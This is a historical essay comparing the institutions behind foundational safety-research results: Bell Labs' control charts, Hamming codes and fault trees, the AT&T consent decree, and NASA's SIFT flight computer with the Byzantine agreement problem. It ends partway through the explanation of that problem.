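# Which institutional arrangements have produced breakthroughs in safety research

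## What counts as a safety breakthrough, and how institutions can be compared

Safety-critical research aims to prevent technological failures that could kill people or cause very large losses. Many of its basic tools date from the middle of the twentieth century. Error-correcting codes let a computer find and repair a corrupted digit. Fault trees trace an accident back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Byzantine fault tolerance keeps a group of computers in agreement when some of them send false messages. Design rules for nuclear weapons keep them from detonating in a fire or a crash. The people who developed these tools worked for very different employers, including a telephone monopoly, a contract research institute in California and a government weapons laboratory. Which of those arrangements helped is an old question in the history of technology, and it has become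 a practical one again because companies and governments are deciding how to organise research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

### Safety, reliability and adoption

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned losses that people are not prepared to accept. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) treats confusing the two as one of the most pervasive mistakes in engineering. A chemical plant that makes its product on schedule for years while releasing toxic material is reliable but unsafe.

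A machine can also fail when its parts all work as designed. When NASA's Mars Polar Lander descended towards Mars in 1999, its landing legs gave off spurious signals as they unfolded, as expected. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the descent engines, so the lander crashed. Making the legs or the software more reliable would not have saved the spacecraft, because both had done what they were designed to do.

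Reliability has the simpler mathematics. During the Second World War the mathematician Robert Lusser, a consultant on the German V-1 missile, derived a law for systems that work only if every component works. As Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, state it, the reliability of the whole is the product of the reliabilities of the parts:

R = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

If a system needs all of its hundred parts, and each part works 99% of the time, the system works about 37% of the time, provided the parts fail independently. On the same assumption, two safeguards that each fail once in a thousand demands should fail together once in a million. But a single fire could destroy both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Leveson, writing in Communications of the ACM, complains that most probabilistic risk assessments still count only random hardware failures and assume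 they are independent.

Reliability and safety sometimes conflict. Huang and Safie's *Addressing Uniqueness and Unison of Reliability and Safety for a Better Integration* compares a rocket with one engine to a rocket with several. The single engine has fewer parts to go wrong and is generally more reliable, but a vehicle that can keep flying after losing one of several engines is probably safer for its crew. Leveson makes the same point about nuclear weapons, where the most effective protections against accidental detonation also make the weapon less likely to detonate when intended. A builder can therefore accept a safety finding as true and still have a reason to resist it, which matters for any comparison of institutions.

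For comparing institutions, a foundational result is a method, theorem or design principle on which later safety work in several fields rests. This is distinct from adoption, the use of a finding in systems that people build and operate, which can come decades late. Fault tree analysis was popular in American aerospace by the mid-1960s and remained available to NASA. Early in the Apollo programme, however, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. NASA responded by dropping quantitative risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, according to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002).

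### Four institutional forms

Corporate laboratories, funding agencies, national laboratories and consortia account for most of this work. Useful points of comparison are who pays, who picks the problem, who can block publication and who must act on the findings.

A corporate laboratory belongs to a company. The standard example is Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), the research arm of AT&T. AT&T held a government-granted telephone monopoly and paid for research out of its regulated rates, which the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) describes as in effect a tax on consumers. Managers assigned most of the work. Richard Hamming, who invented error-correcting codes there, recalled that new researchers got freedom only after demonstrating ability, and that he did much of his work on codes at home, at odd moments. The company also controlled publication. Hamming and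 Holbrook applied for a patent, *Error-Detecting and Correcting System* (1950), on 11 January 1950 and assigned it to Bell Labs. Hamming's scientific paper, *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950), followed in April in the company's own journal. In a later lecture, *Error Correcting Codes* (1995), Hamming said patent troubles had delayed publication by about eighteen months.

A company that owns a research finding decides whether it gets used. AT&T ran the telephone network, so it stood to gain from fewer errors in it. But IBM was slow to sell two of its own inventions, the relational database and a simplified type of processor, because they competed with products it already sold.

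Funding agencies spend public money on research by outside groups. At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, program managers had wide discretion over what to start. In the 1960s and 1970s, a program budget needed only two approvals, from the office director and the head of the agency. The National Science Foundation relied more on peer review and made smaller awards to individual investigators. DARPA encouraged open publication despite its military purpose, though a defence sponsor can still classify the work it funds. Neither a pure funder nor the university group it pays operates anything, so after publication another organization has to put the finding into practice. NASA is a mixed case, since it funds outside researchers and also flies the spacecraft.

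National laboratories are government-owned and have a lasting mission. In the United States, a contractor usually runs them. Sandia, in New Mexico, engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. On 13 May 1949, President Truman wrote to the president of AT&T about having Bell Labs manage Sandia (Sandia Lab News, 2019). AT&T's president worried about a pending antitrust suit and preferred to take no profit and no fee. The company ran Sandia on those terms for decades. *Contracting in the national interest* covers the origins of the contract. The government pays, sets the mission and decides what stays secret. It also owns the weapons, so it both receives safety warnings and bears the cost of acting on them.

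In a consortium, several organisations share data, costs or standards. SEMATECH brought together twelve large American semiconductor manufacturers for research they were willing to do jointly, and the federal government invested $100 million a year in it for seven years. Members negotiate the agenda and can usually withhold sensitive data. Membership alone seldom obliges them to act on what the others learn.

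### The main cases

| Date | Result | Who did the work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1930s | Statistical quality control | Bell Labs | AT&T |
| 1950 | Error-correcting codes | Bell Labs | AT&T |
| 1957 | AGREE report on electronic reliability | Committee of military and industry members | US Department of Defense |
| 1961–62 | Fault tree analysis | Bell Labs | US Air Force |
| 1960s–70s | Design rules against accidental nuclear detonation | Sandia, under AT&T management | Atomic Energy Commission |
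| 1975 | Risk assessment of whole nuclear power plants | Study group led by Norman Rasmussen | Atomic Energy Commission, then Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| 1982 | Byzantine fault tolerance | SRI International | NASA and two US Army bodies |

A single company both funded and did the work in only two of the seven rows. In the other five, government provided the money, and most of the researchers worked outside the body that supplied it. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) was written at SRI International, a contract research institute, with support from NASA, the Ballistic Missile Defense Systems Command and the Army Research Office. That result could be credited to either DARPA-style funding or independent institutes.

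Which institution gets credit for the fault tree depends on which contribution one counts. Ericson (1999) traces the technique to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs, who developed it for the Air Force to evaluate the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. The Air Force later wrote the method into a contract. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* cites a contractual duty to determine the probabilities of inadvertent and faulty launches. Boeing credited Bell Labs with the concept, set common ground rules for itself and six other contractors, and arranged monthly meetings between them. Any contractor could recommend a change to the missile, and the Air Force decided whether to make it. Ericson reports that Boeing was applying fault trees to commercial aircraft by about 1966. So a corporate laboratory supplied the idea, a military customer set the problem and had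 the authority to act on the results, and a different company brought the method into general use. Without any one of them, the fault tree might not have been used beyond launch controls.

Even the work in the two AT&T rows was less self-contained than it looks. Hamming began thinking about error correction because of failures in a computer that Bell Labs had built for the Army's proving ground at Aberdeen.

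### Why famous cases mislead

A table like this one contains only successes, so it can't show whether an arrangement makes success more likely. Suppose that nine out of ten celebrated results came from laboratories that let researchers choose their own problems. That would not be evidence for the policy if nine out of ten laboratories of the period, counting those that discovered nothing, also had it. Hamming advised his students to study successes and ignore mistakes because there are so many ways of being wrong. That may be good advice for a young researcher, but someone comparing institutions needs the failures as a control group.

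In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) find this error in a school of safety research that studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar operations to learn what habits kept them safe. One member of the school proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that it is hard to think of an organisation that would fail this test. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over a common period, and by that measure carrier landings look relatively dangerous.

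Failures are also harder to look up. The Apollo estimate changed NASA's safety practice for two decades, yet the agency's own handbook can describe it only as a calculation "of some sort". Private firms have even less reason to preserve or release such material, and in the Minuteman programme Boeing had to delete other contractors' proprietary data from its published reports. The recollections of people who succeeded survive best, but they have limits. Hamming warned his audience that by putting events into words soon afterwards he had "pretty well froze the situation", and that he could offer only a superficial view.

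The cases are few and not fully independent. AT&T appears in four of the seven rows, three times through Bell Labs and once as the manager of Sandia. If something about AT&T was responsible, such as its monopoly income, hiring or engineering habits, those four rows are closer to one observation than to four. There is some independence elsewhere. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) describes nuclear power, civil aviation, the chemical industry and the military as developing safety engineering in parallel after the Second World War, with very different approaches. But people and methods such as the fault tree moved between these fields, which limits how far they can be treated as separate trials.

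Fame is also a poor measure of importance, because it depends on presentation and on what happens later. In a note on the 1982 paper, Lamport writes that the main reason for publishing it was to give a new name to a problem that an earlier paper had already introduced. He had noticed how much attention computer scientists paid to a puzzle about dining philosophers and concluded that a story would help. The National Research Council observes that nobody fully appreciated the mathematics of one-way functions until it turned out to provide a basis for public-key cryptography. The council considers the benefits of federal research difficult, "if not impossible", to quantify, partly because such delays can run to decades. Historians therefore have to judge what to include. *Highlights from the early (and pre-) history of reliability engineering* (Saleh and Marais, 2006) gives the AGREE report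 a foundational role in the field and acknowledges that its choice of events is partly subjective.

Writers who apply this history to AI also select which cases to study. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, chosen chiefly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments and industry had governed them. It finds no perfect match for AI among them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case. It defends the practice on the narrower grounds that a precedent can supply concepts and warnings even where the technologies differ, and that discovering why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. That seems right, but it supports using history to generate and test explanations,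 not copying an institution because it once produced something good.

### What better evidence would look like

One better method is to follow a single institution through a change in its arrangements. Bell Labs kept its name and many of its staff when the AT&T monopoly ended in 1984, and the National Research Council reports that it then made a more conscious effort to tie long-term research to corporate needs. IBM's laboratories shifted in the same direction as the company's dominance declined. Such comparisons hold the people and traditions roughly constant but can't control for the period, and by the 1980s the technology had changed too.

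Another way to compare institutions is to find similar ones that had the same opportunity and responded differently. The nuclear industry and NASA both had access to fault trees, but the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, several years before NASA returned to it. In a smaller example from research funding, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research turned down Michael Stonebraker's work on relational databases because the Defense Department was already supporting other database research. The National Science Foundation and two other military offices paid for it, and the approach became a dominant one. A single rejected proposal reveals little about DARPA, but a large sample of proposals that one agency refused and another funded would reveal a good deal about how each chose.

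The most convincing evidence would come from natural experiments, in which something unrelated to the quality of the research changes how an institution works. Truman's 1949 letter to AT&T doesn't qualify, because the government approached the company for its industrial and research record. The break-up of AT&T comes closer, because it changed who paid for Bell Labs and resulted from an antitrust case about telephones, not from how well the lab's researchers were doing.

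## Bell Labs and research by the operator that pays for failures

Until 1984, AT&T designed, manufactured and ran the telephone exchanges in most of the United States, and repaired them when they broke down. In 1956 it owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones, according to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017). Its operating companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which had more than 90% of the American market. Western Electric built on research from Bell Labs. Together these companies made up the Bell System.

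This structure may explain why a telephone company did so much early work on reliability. An independent manufacturer is paid when it ships a machine, and the buyer bears much of the cost of later breakdowns. AT&T was its own buyer, so it bore that cost itself. It also expected to keep equipment for a long time. Engineers writing in the Bell System Technical Journal (1969) thought the exchanges of their day would probably still be in service twenty to forty years later. A small saving on repairs, multiplied over millions of lines and several decades, could justify years of research. The designers could also learn what failed from sister companies, whereas an outside supplier would have had to ask its customers.

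Noll, who worked at Bell Labs as an engineer in the 1960s, recalls in *Memories* (2015) that it was mainly a development organisation. Bell Labs had over 14,000 employees in 1965, about 6% of them in the formal research area. The Bell System spent about 2.8% of its revenue on research and development in the mid-1960s, and about 0.3% on research alone. Western Electric paid for most of the development work, so most people at Bell Labs were designing things for a sister company to make.

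### Control charts

The Bell System's work on quality began before Bell Labs existed. Miranti, in *From Product Inspection to Statistical Quality Control*, divides it into two stages. In the first, the company grew by extending its network and acquiring factories, and inspectors checked products in the plants. From about 1913, regulation and technological limits slowed that expansion. Managers then looked for gains inside the existing network, including more reliable apparatus, and their staff began to apply probability theory to quality.

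Walter Shewhart, a physicist in Western Electric's engineering department, proposed the control chart in 1924. Bell Labs grew mostly out of that department at the start of 1925.

Shewhart's problem arises in any factory. Suppose 5% of a plant's relays are normally defective, and an inspector tests a random sample of 100 every day. One day eight are bad instead of the expected five. If the difference is due to chance, resetting the machines wastes time and may make the output worse, but if a tool has worn out, waiting produces more bad relays.

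An engineer can calculate the spread that chance alone would produce. For a true defect rate p and samples of size n, the standard deviation of the defect rate in a sample is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/100) ≈ 0.0218

Shewhart drew limits three standard deviations above and below the average. Here the upper limit is 5% + 6.5% = 11.5%, and the lower limit is set to zero because it would otherwise be negative. An inspector who finds eight bad relays in a sample of 100 should therefore leave the machines alone, but twelve would be a reason to look for a cause. While the true rate stays at 5%, only about four samples in a thousand will contain twelve or more bad relays. If the rate doubles to 10%, about 30% of samples will cross the limit, so daily sampling will reveal the change after three or four days on average. Because the lower limit is zero, even a sample with no bad relays can't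 signal that the process has improved.

Ordinary inspection removes bad relays after they are made. A control chart helps staff find the cause of the defects, such as a worn tool, which is worth more to a company that must send someone to replace each bad relay the inspectors miss. Miranti credits the new methods with lowering costs and risk and with giving rise to a profession of quality engineering, which spread to many industries in the United States and abroad. Shewhart published a full account in 1931, so the method is often dated to the early 1930s. The operator's own costs explain the control chart better than they explain the other Bell Labs results considered here.

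### Error-correcting codes

Hamming's code of 1950 owed less to those costs, since it grew out of the failures of the Army's computer. Engineers could already detect a single error by adding one extra bit to each word, called a parity bit, chosen to make the total number of 1s even. If one bit flipped, the total became odd, so the machine could detect that the word was wrong but not which bit to change. Hamming applied several parity checks to overlapping groups of bits, so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the error.

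In a seven-bit word, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits. Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7. Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. Each group must contain an even number of 1s. To store the data 1011, the machine works out that the check bits must be 0, 1 and 0. Suppose the bit in position 6 then flips:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
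|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word as stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Word as read | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Check 1 now covers 0, 1, 0 and 1, an even number of 1s, so it passes. Check 2 covers 1, 1, 0 and 1, so it fails. Check 4 covers 0, 0, 0 and 1, so it fails too. Since 2 + 4 = 6, the machine flips bit 6 back. This works for every position because each one belongs to exactly those checks whose numbers add up to it. Position 7, for example, belongs to all three checks, since 1 + 2 + 4 = 7.

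The method fails when two bits flip. If bits 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, and the machine wrongly changes bit 5. Adding a parity bit over the whole word lets the machine detect double errors. Two flips leave the overall parity even but make some of the other checks fail, and when the machine finds that combination, it does not attempt a correction.

Three check bits for four data bits is a lot, but the proportion falls quickly for longer words. With r check bits there are 2ʳ possible patterns of passes and failures. The machine needs one pattern for each possible error position and one for no error, so k data bits require 2ʳ ≥ k + r + 1. A word with 37 data bits needs only six check bits.

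### Keeping an electronic exchange running

That 37-bit word comes from the memory of a telephone exchange. Bell Labs spent two decades after the Second World War developing exchanges that ran on a stored computer program, and reliability was one of the hardest parts. In the older electromechanical exchanges, several control units shared the work, so losing one only reduced the number of calls the exchange could handle. In the new design, a single fast processor controlled everything, so a failure there would stop the whole exchange, as its designers explained in the Bell System Technical Journal (1964). The designers had to match the reliability customers already had.

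Toy (1978), in *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors*, gives the target: no more than a few minutes out of service per year, with no more than 0.01% of calls going wrong. Toy ranks only spacecraft computers and American defence installations as more demanding. The designers' main answer was to install two of every essential unit and repair a broken one before its twin failed. If each unit fails at rate λ and crews complete repairs at rate μ, the average time until both are down together is approximately

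MTTF = μ/(2λ²)

The formula combines the rate at which either unit fails first, 2λ, with the probability that the other fails during the repair, about λ/μ. If each processor fails once in a thousand hours and a repair takes two hours, the pair will last 250,000 hours on average, or more than 28 years. If repairs take twenty hours, the average drops below three years. A company that employed both the designers and the repair crews could work on both the failure rate and the repair time.

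Fast repair depends on noticing the fault. In the first large exchange, the No. 1, both processors handled the same calls in step, and circuits compared selected groups of 24 bits inside them every 5.5 microseconds. When the two differed, a program worked out which processor was faulty. If neither processor was reliable enough to run that program, a timer tried different combinations of units until one passed a test program that had only one correct path through it. Engineers also deliberately introduced more than 50,000 faults into the control unit of a trial exchange at Morris, Illinois. They printed the test results for each fault in a dictionary, where a technician could look up the symptoms and find which circuit boards to suspect.

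The same trial led Bell Labs to use Hamming's code in the No. 1. The memory at Morris was not very reliable, and the code had been highly effective in keeping the exchange working. The designers were unsure about the new type of memory in the No. 1, so they stored seven check bits with each 37-bit word, enough for single-error correction plus an overall parity bit. Experience with a smaller private exchange later showed that the new memory was very reliable, so the designers of the next model, the No. 2, saved money by keeping only one parity bit. The No. 1A also omitted the code, because it could reload a spare block of memory from disk in less than a second. Bell Labs dropped its own invention when experience showed that something cheaper would do, which seems to be good evidence that field data guided the designs.

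Toy also reports that hardware accounted for only 20% of the downtime due to the processor, although engineers had usually blamed it for all the time that exchanges were down. Software errors caused 15%, and mistakes by maintenance and office staff, such as pulling a board out of the working processor while repairing the other one, caused about 30%. The largest share, 35%, came from failures of the recovery system itself, for instance when it missed a fault or could not assemble a working set of units. The formula for duplicated units covers none of these other causes, because the two processors ran the same programs and relied on the same staff. The No. 1 had many outages when it first entered service, and the rate fell over the next decade as Bell Labs fixed the programs and the staff gained experience.

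### Fault trees

The fault tree came out of a different arrangement, since AT&T did not operate the Minuteman missile and would not have paid for the damage from an accidental launch. The Air Force hired Bell Labs to study the launch control system and identify the parts whose failure would make such a launch significantly more likely. The Air Force also set the scope, and the contract left out the missile's second and third stages. Bell Labs had relevant experience because the launch control system was a network that carried coded signals over cables to switches at the far end.

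Boeing reprinted parts of the Bell Labs report of September 1962 in its own plan for the missile. The report introduces the method with a domestic hot-water tank that might burst. The analyst starts from the accident, F, and works backwards. The tank bursts only if the relief valve fails to open (A) and the heating also fails to shut off. The heating can stay on because the temperature sensor fails (B), the controller fails (C) or the gas valve sticks open (D). In Boolean algebra, where multiplication means "and" and addition means "or", this is

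F = A × (B + C + D)

If the faults are independent and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring over some period, the chance of a burst tank is about 0.001 × 0.003, or three in a million. The order of events also matters. The dangerous sequence begins with a broken relief valve that nobody has noticed. If the valve is working when the heating sticks on, water floods the basement and someone turns off the gas.

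Multiplication makes layered protection look extremely strong. If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the probability of the accident is

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

or one in a billion. Now add a common-cause failure, such as a fire that destroys all three, with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The total becomes about 0.000010001. The fire accounts for 99.99% of the risk, and the true figure is ten thousand times worse than the calculation suggested. Making every safeguard ten times better would reduce the independent part to one in a trillion and leave the total almost exactly where it was. The money would be better spent on moving one safeguard to another room.

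Boeing's plan includes a general rule for this problem. If the same event appears in two branches that meet at an "and", multiplying the branches always gives too low a probability. For example, suppose one safeguard fails if A or B occurs, and another fails if A or C occurs. Boolean algebra reduces (A + B)(A + C) to A + BC. If A has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and B and C each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, multiplying the branches gives about one in a million, while the correct answer is about eleven in a million. A looks negligible within each branch because B or C is a hundred times more likely, but Boeing explicitly warns against dropping it.

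The algebra only helps with shared causes that someone has drawn on the tree. Under its ground rules, Boeing assumed that failures occurred at random and that the system started out "properly connected and properly operated". The plan's definition of a fault excluded human intervention. These rules made the job manageable for seven contractors, but they left out wiring mistakes and operator errors, which can disable several safeguards at once. Toy's figures for telephone exchanges later showed that such errors can be a large part of the total.

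The Bell Labs analysts acknowledged that their failure model ignored both early defects and wear. They warned that people tend to trust definite numbers once they have them, "forgetting their shaky foundations", and described their figures as "not sacred". They valued the calculation mainly for showing which parts of the system were critical. To make small probabilities easier to grasp, they converted one into time. In a deliberately artificial model, random signals had a 5.6 in 100,000 chance of producing a launch code at a group of ten missiles in ten years, or about one such code in 200,000 years.

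They also worked out how much protection inspections provide. Let two components have failure rates λ₁ and λ₂ over a period T, with an accident only if both are broken at once. If staff examine one of them at n equally spaced times, the last at the end of the period, and fix whatever they find, the probability of an accident is approximately

P ≈ ½ λ₁λ₂T² (1 + 1/n)

Checking only one of the components, once at the midpoint (n = 2), cuts the risk by 25% compared with no checks before the end. Nine checks (n = 10) cut it by 45%, and even continuous monitoring of that component can't cut it by more than 50%. Because the two rates enter the formula in the same way, it makes no difference whether staff inspect the more reliable component or the less reliable one. The analysts found this surprising and thought it might matter for maintenance schedules.

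Fault tree analysis spread from Bell Labs through Boeing. According to Ericson's *Fault Tree Analysis* (2000), Dave Haasl of Boeing recognised the method's value in 1963, and the first technical papers on it appeared at a system safety conference in Seattle in June 1965. Nuclear engineers adopted it in the 1970s, and the chemical industry followed in the 1980s. Boeing also changed what the method covered. *Fault Tree for Safety*, the company's guide to using it in aircraft design, tells analysts to include human error and describes using flight simulators to estimate how often crews would fail at a task.

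### The 1956 consent decree

Other industries also needed access to Bell Labs' findings, and antitrust law provided some of it. In January 1949 the federal government sued AT&T, accusing it of monopolising telephone equipment. The government wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing firms. The Department of Defense lobbied against a break-up because it relied on Bell Labs for military research and on AT&T to manage Sandia. In 1954 AT&T proposed a milder settlement, in which its main concession was to license its patents.

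The case ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license all its existing patents without royalties to any applicant except three large electrical companies that already had exchange agreements with it. This opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the country, for which AT&T had previously charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the net sales price. AT&T could still charge reasonable royalties on patents issued after the decree.

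Watzinger and colleagues use the decree to estimate how much the patents had been holding back other companies. They measure how much those companies built on Bell patents by counting citations in their later patents. To estimate how many citations there would have been without the decree, they compare the Bell patents with others from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations before 1949. They restrict the main analysis to patents published before the lawsuit, in case the suit changed what AT&T chose to patent. This leaves 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents.

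The two groups received similar numbers of citations from 1949 to 1954. Citations to the Bell patents then rose from 1955, a plausible date because AT&T had offered to license them the year before. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired. Overall, other companies' citations increased by 17%, or about 1,000 citations in five years. Start-ups and individual inventors increased theirs by 32%, while large and older companies increased theirs by only about 6%. In a separate comparison of technical fields, patenting grew by 25% more in the first five years in fields where the decree had opened patents than in similar fields where it had not.

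None of the increase in citations came from telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit targeted. The researchers argue that free patents were little use to a rival that had nobody to sell to. AT&T's operating companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. The later journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), reaches the same conclusion, finding a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications.

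The study is carefully designed, and the matching trends before 1955 make its comparison fairly convincing. Citations are a rough measure, since patent examiners add some of them. More importantly for safety, the study covers AT&T's patents in general, most of which had nothing to do with preventing failures. Hamming's patent, issued in 1951, fell under the decree but came too late for the main sample. Control charts and fault trees, as methods of analysis, spread through publications and contracts, so free patents probably made little difference to them. The study is better evidence about who could use Bell Labs' work than about what produced it.

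### Objections to the Bell System as a model

Telephone customers, who had no alternative supplier, paid for all this. Noll, a loyal former employee, calls AT&T a "benevolent monopoly" and research a bargain. By Noll's figures, three cents of a ten-dollar telephone bill went to research and another 25 cents to development. But those figures leave out whatever customers overpaid for equipment and service because nobody could compete, and the inventions that outsiders never made because they couldn't sell them to the Bell System. The lack of any response within telecommunications after 1956 suggests that the second loss was real, though nobody can quantify it.

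Regulation also complicates the claim that AT&T paid for its own failures. Regulators set telephone rates to cover the company's costs and provide a return on its capital. When they accepted repair bills as a cost, subscribers paid for them. A guaranteed return on capital can even encourage a company to install more equipment than it needs, which may partly explain why installing two of everything seemed reasonable. AT&T still had to organise the repairs and answer for bad service, and it could generally keep any savings until regulators next reviewed its rates. It therefore probably had an incentive to prevent failures, but a weaker one than if it had borne their full cost. Steady funding and access to failure data may have mattered more.

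Deployment could be very slow. The Bell Laboratories Record (1965) describes electronic switching as Bell Labs' largest sustained effort toward a single goal for the Bell System. Research began right after the Second World War, a development group formed in 1953, and the first regular commercial exchange opened in 1965. Owning the old network was one reason for the delay. The designers considered it "inconceivable" to modify the exchanges already in service, so every new exchange had to work with them, and old equipment was replaced only gradually as it wore out. By 1978 more than a thousand No. 1 exchanges served over 15 million subscribers, but the Bell System had more than 30 million lines as early as 1960. A competitor without an old network might have moved faster, but it might also have accepted more outages. A company that runs a service people depend on has good reason to test a new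 design for years.

The hardest objection to answer is that the operator doesn't pay for harm to other people. If someone couldn't reach a doctor because an exchange was down, the loss never appeared in AT&T's accounts. The reliability target for the new exchanges was based on the performance of the old ones, which customers were used to, and not on any estimate of how much an outage harmed the public. For telephones, the company's interests and the public's were probably close enough, since a dead exchange was bad for both AT&T and its customers. But an accidental missile launch would have killed people who had no connection with the company that made the faulty part. The fault tree is the only one of these results that started from a risk of mass death, and Bell Labs developed it because the Air Force ordered the study and paid for it.

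## NASA, DARPA and agencies that set a target for outside researchers

The Air Force paid Bell Labs to study accidental missile launches, a problem that a telephone company had no business reason to work on. NASA and DARPA have used the same approach with smaller contractors. The agency sets a requirement that nobody yet knows how to meet, picks a group outside government to work on it, pays that group for several years and usually lets it publish. The researchers don't sell the final product or pay for its failures.

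Private companies often have little reason to fund fundamental research. According to the National Research Council, IBM and AT&T both started small artificial intelligence programmes in the 1950s, then turned them towards more practical topics when it seemed that fundamental research might take over a decade to yield benefits. Federal agencies, mainly DARPA, kept investing. The council adds that companies avoid research whose benefits they can't keep from competitors. This applies to many safety results. For example, a theorem about faulty computers is as useful to one aircraft manufacturer as to another.

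### A flight computer for NASA

Airliners of the 1970s carried computers, but the crew could always take over from them or divert to another airport. NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by being much less naturally stable, so a computer would have to correct the controls constantly. Lamport writes in *From Byzantine Generals to Hackers* that the wings would fall off if these corrections stopped for more than 20 milliseconds.

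The Federal Aviation Administration and NASA proposed that a flight-control computer should have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a life-threatening failure during a ten-hour flight. *Design Verification of SIFT* (Moser, Melliar-Smith and Schwartz, 1987) equates this to about one failure in a million years of operation. No test could run long enough to demonstrate that rate, so SIFT's designers had to calculate it from the failure rates of the parts.

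NASA's Langley Research Center gave the problem to SRI International, a contract research institute in California whose computer scientists had been working on fault tolerance since 1961 (Goldberg, *A History of Research in Fault Tolerant Computing at SRI International*). The first contract ran from October 1972 to October 1973 and paid SRI to work out what an advanced airliner would need and to compare possible designs, including one SRI called SIFT, for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. A second contract paid for a detailed design in 1975 and early 1976 (Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues, 1982, *Design Study of Software-Implemented Fault-Tolerance (SIFT) Computer*). Bendix Corporation then built the machine, and SRI was still publishing proofs about it in 1987. The oil embargo, which Lamport's talk links to the project, began in October 1973, just as the first contract was ending, so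 it is a better explanation for why NASA continued the work than for why NASA started it.

SIFT consisted of several ordinary minicomputers. Each critical calculation ran on at least three of them, and any processor that needed the answer took a majority vote. Wensley, Lamport and colleagues (1978), in *SIFT*, estimated that a main processor would fail about once in 10,000 hours, which gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. That is a million times too high. A vote among three processors goes wrong if any two of them fail, and the probability of that is about

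3 × 0.001² = 0.000003

or three in a million, which is still 3,000 times too high.

The designers therefore added spare processors. When the votes showed that one processor kept producing wrong answers, the software stopped using it and moved its tasks elsewhere. The designers pessimistically assumed that a second failure during this changeover would be fatal. Suppose there are five processors and the changeover takes one second. The chance that one of the five fails during the flight, and that one of the other four then fails within a second, is about

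(5 × 0.001) × (4 × 0.0001 / 3600) ≈ 0.00000000056

or a little over half of the permitted one in a billion. If the changeover took ten seconds, the system would miss its target more than five times over.

This arithmetic again assumes that failures are independent. To make that assumption more plausible, the designers isolated the processors from one another electrically and allowed each to write only to its own memory. The processors also ran their copies of a task at slightly different times, so a brief electrical disturbance was less likely to corrupt every copy in the same way.

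### Why three computers cannot agree

Voting works only if the non-faulty processors start from the same data and keep roughly the same time. SIFT's clocks had to stay within about 50 microseconds of one another. The traditional method used three clocks, each of which read the other two and adopted the middle value. Suppose clock A is 30 microseconds ahead of clock B, and clock C is faulty. A reads C as 40 microseconds ahead of B, while B reads C as 10 microseconds behind. A compares 40, 30 and 0 and adopts 30, its own value. B compares 30, 0 and −10 and adopts 0, also its own value. Neither clock changes, so A and B drift apart until the system fails.

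An ordinary component failure can cause a fault like this. A failing component may put out a voltage halfway between a 0 and a 1. Lamport and colleagues point out that some processors can read that signal as a 0 and others as a 1, even if they are all connected to the same wire.

The general result first appeared in 1980, from Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. A unit P has a value, such as a sensor reading, to send to the other units. All the sound units must end up using the same value, a condition usually called agreement. And if P itself is sound, they must use the value that P sent, a condition usually called validity. With three units, P, Q and R, any one of which may be faulty, no procedure can guarantee both. Consider three cases:

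| Faulty unit | P sends Q | P sends R | R reports to Q that P sent | Q reports to R that P sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 (false) | 0 |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (false) |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Validity requires Q to use 0 when R is faulty, and R to use 1 when Q is faulty. In the bottom row, P is faulty. Q receives a 0 from P and a report of 1 from R, the same as when R was faulty, so it must again use 0. R receives a 1 from P and a report of 0 from Q, the same as when Q was faulty, so it must again use 1. Q and R are both sound but use different values, which violates agreement. Further rounds of messages don't help if the faulty unit keeps its false reports consistent.

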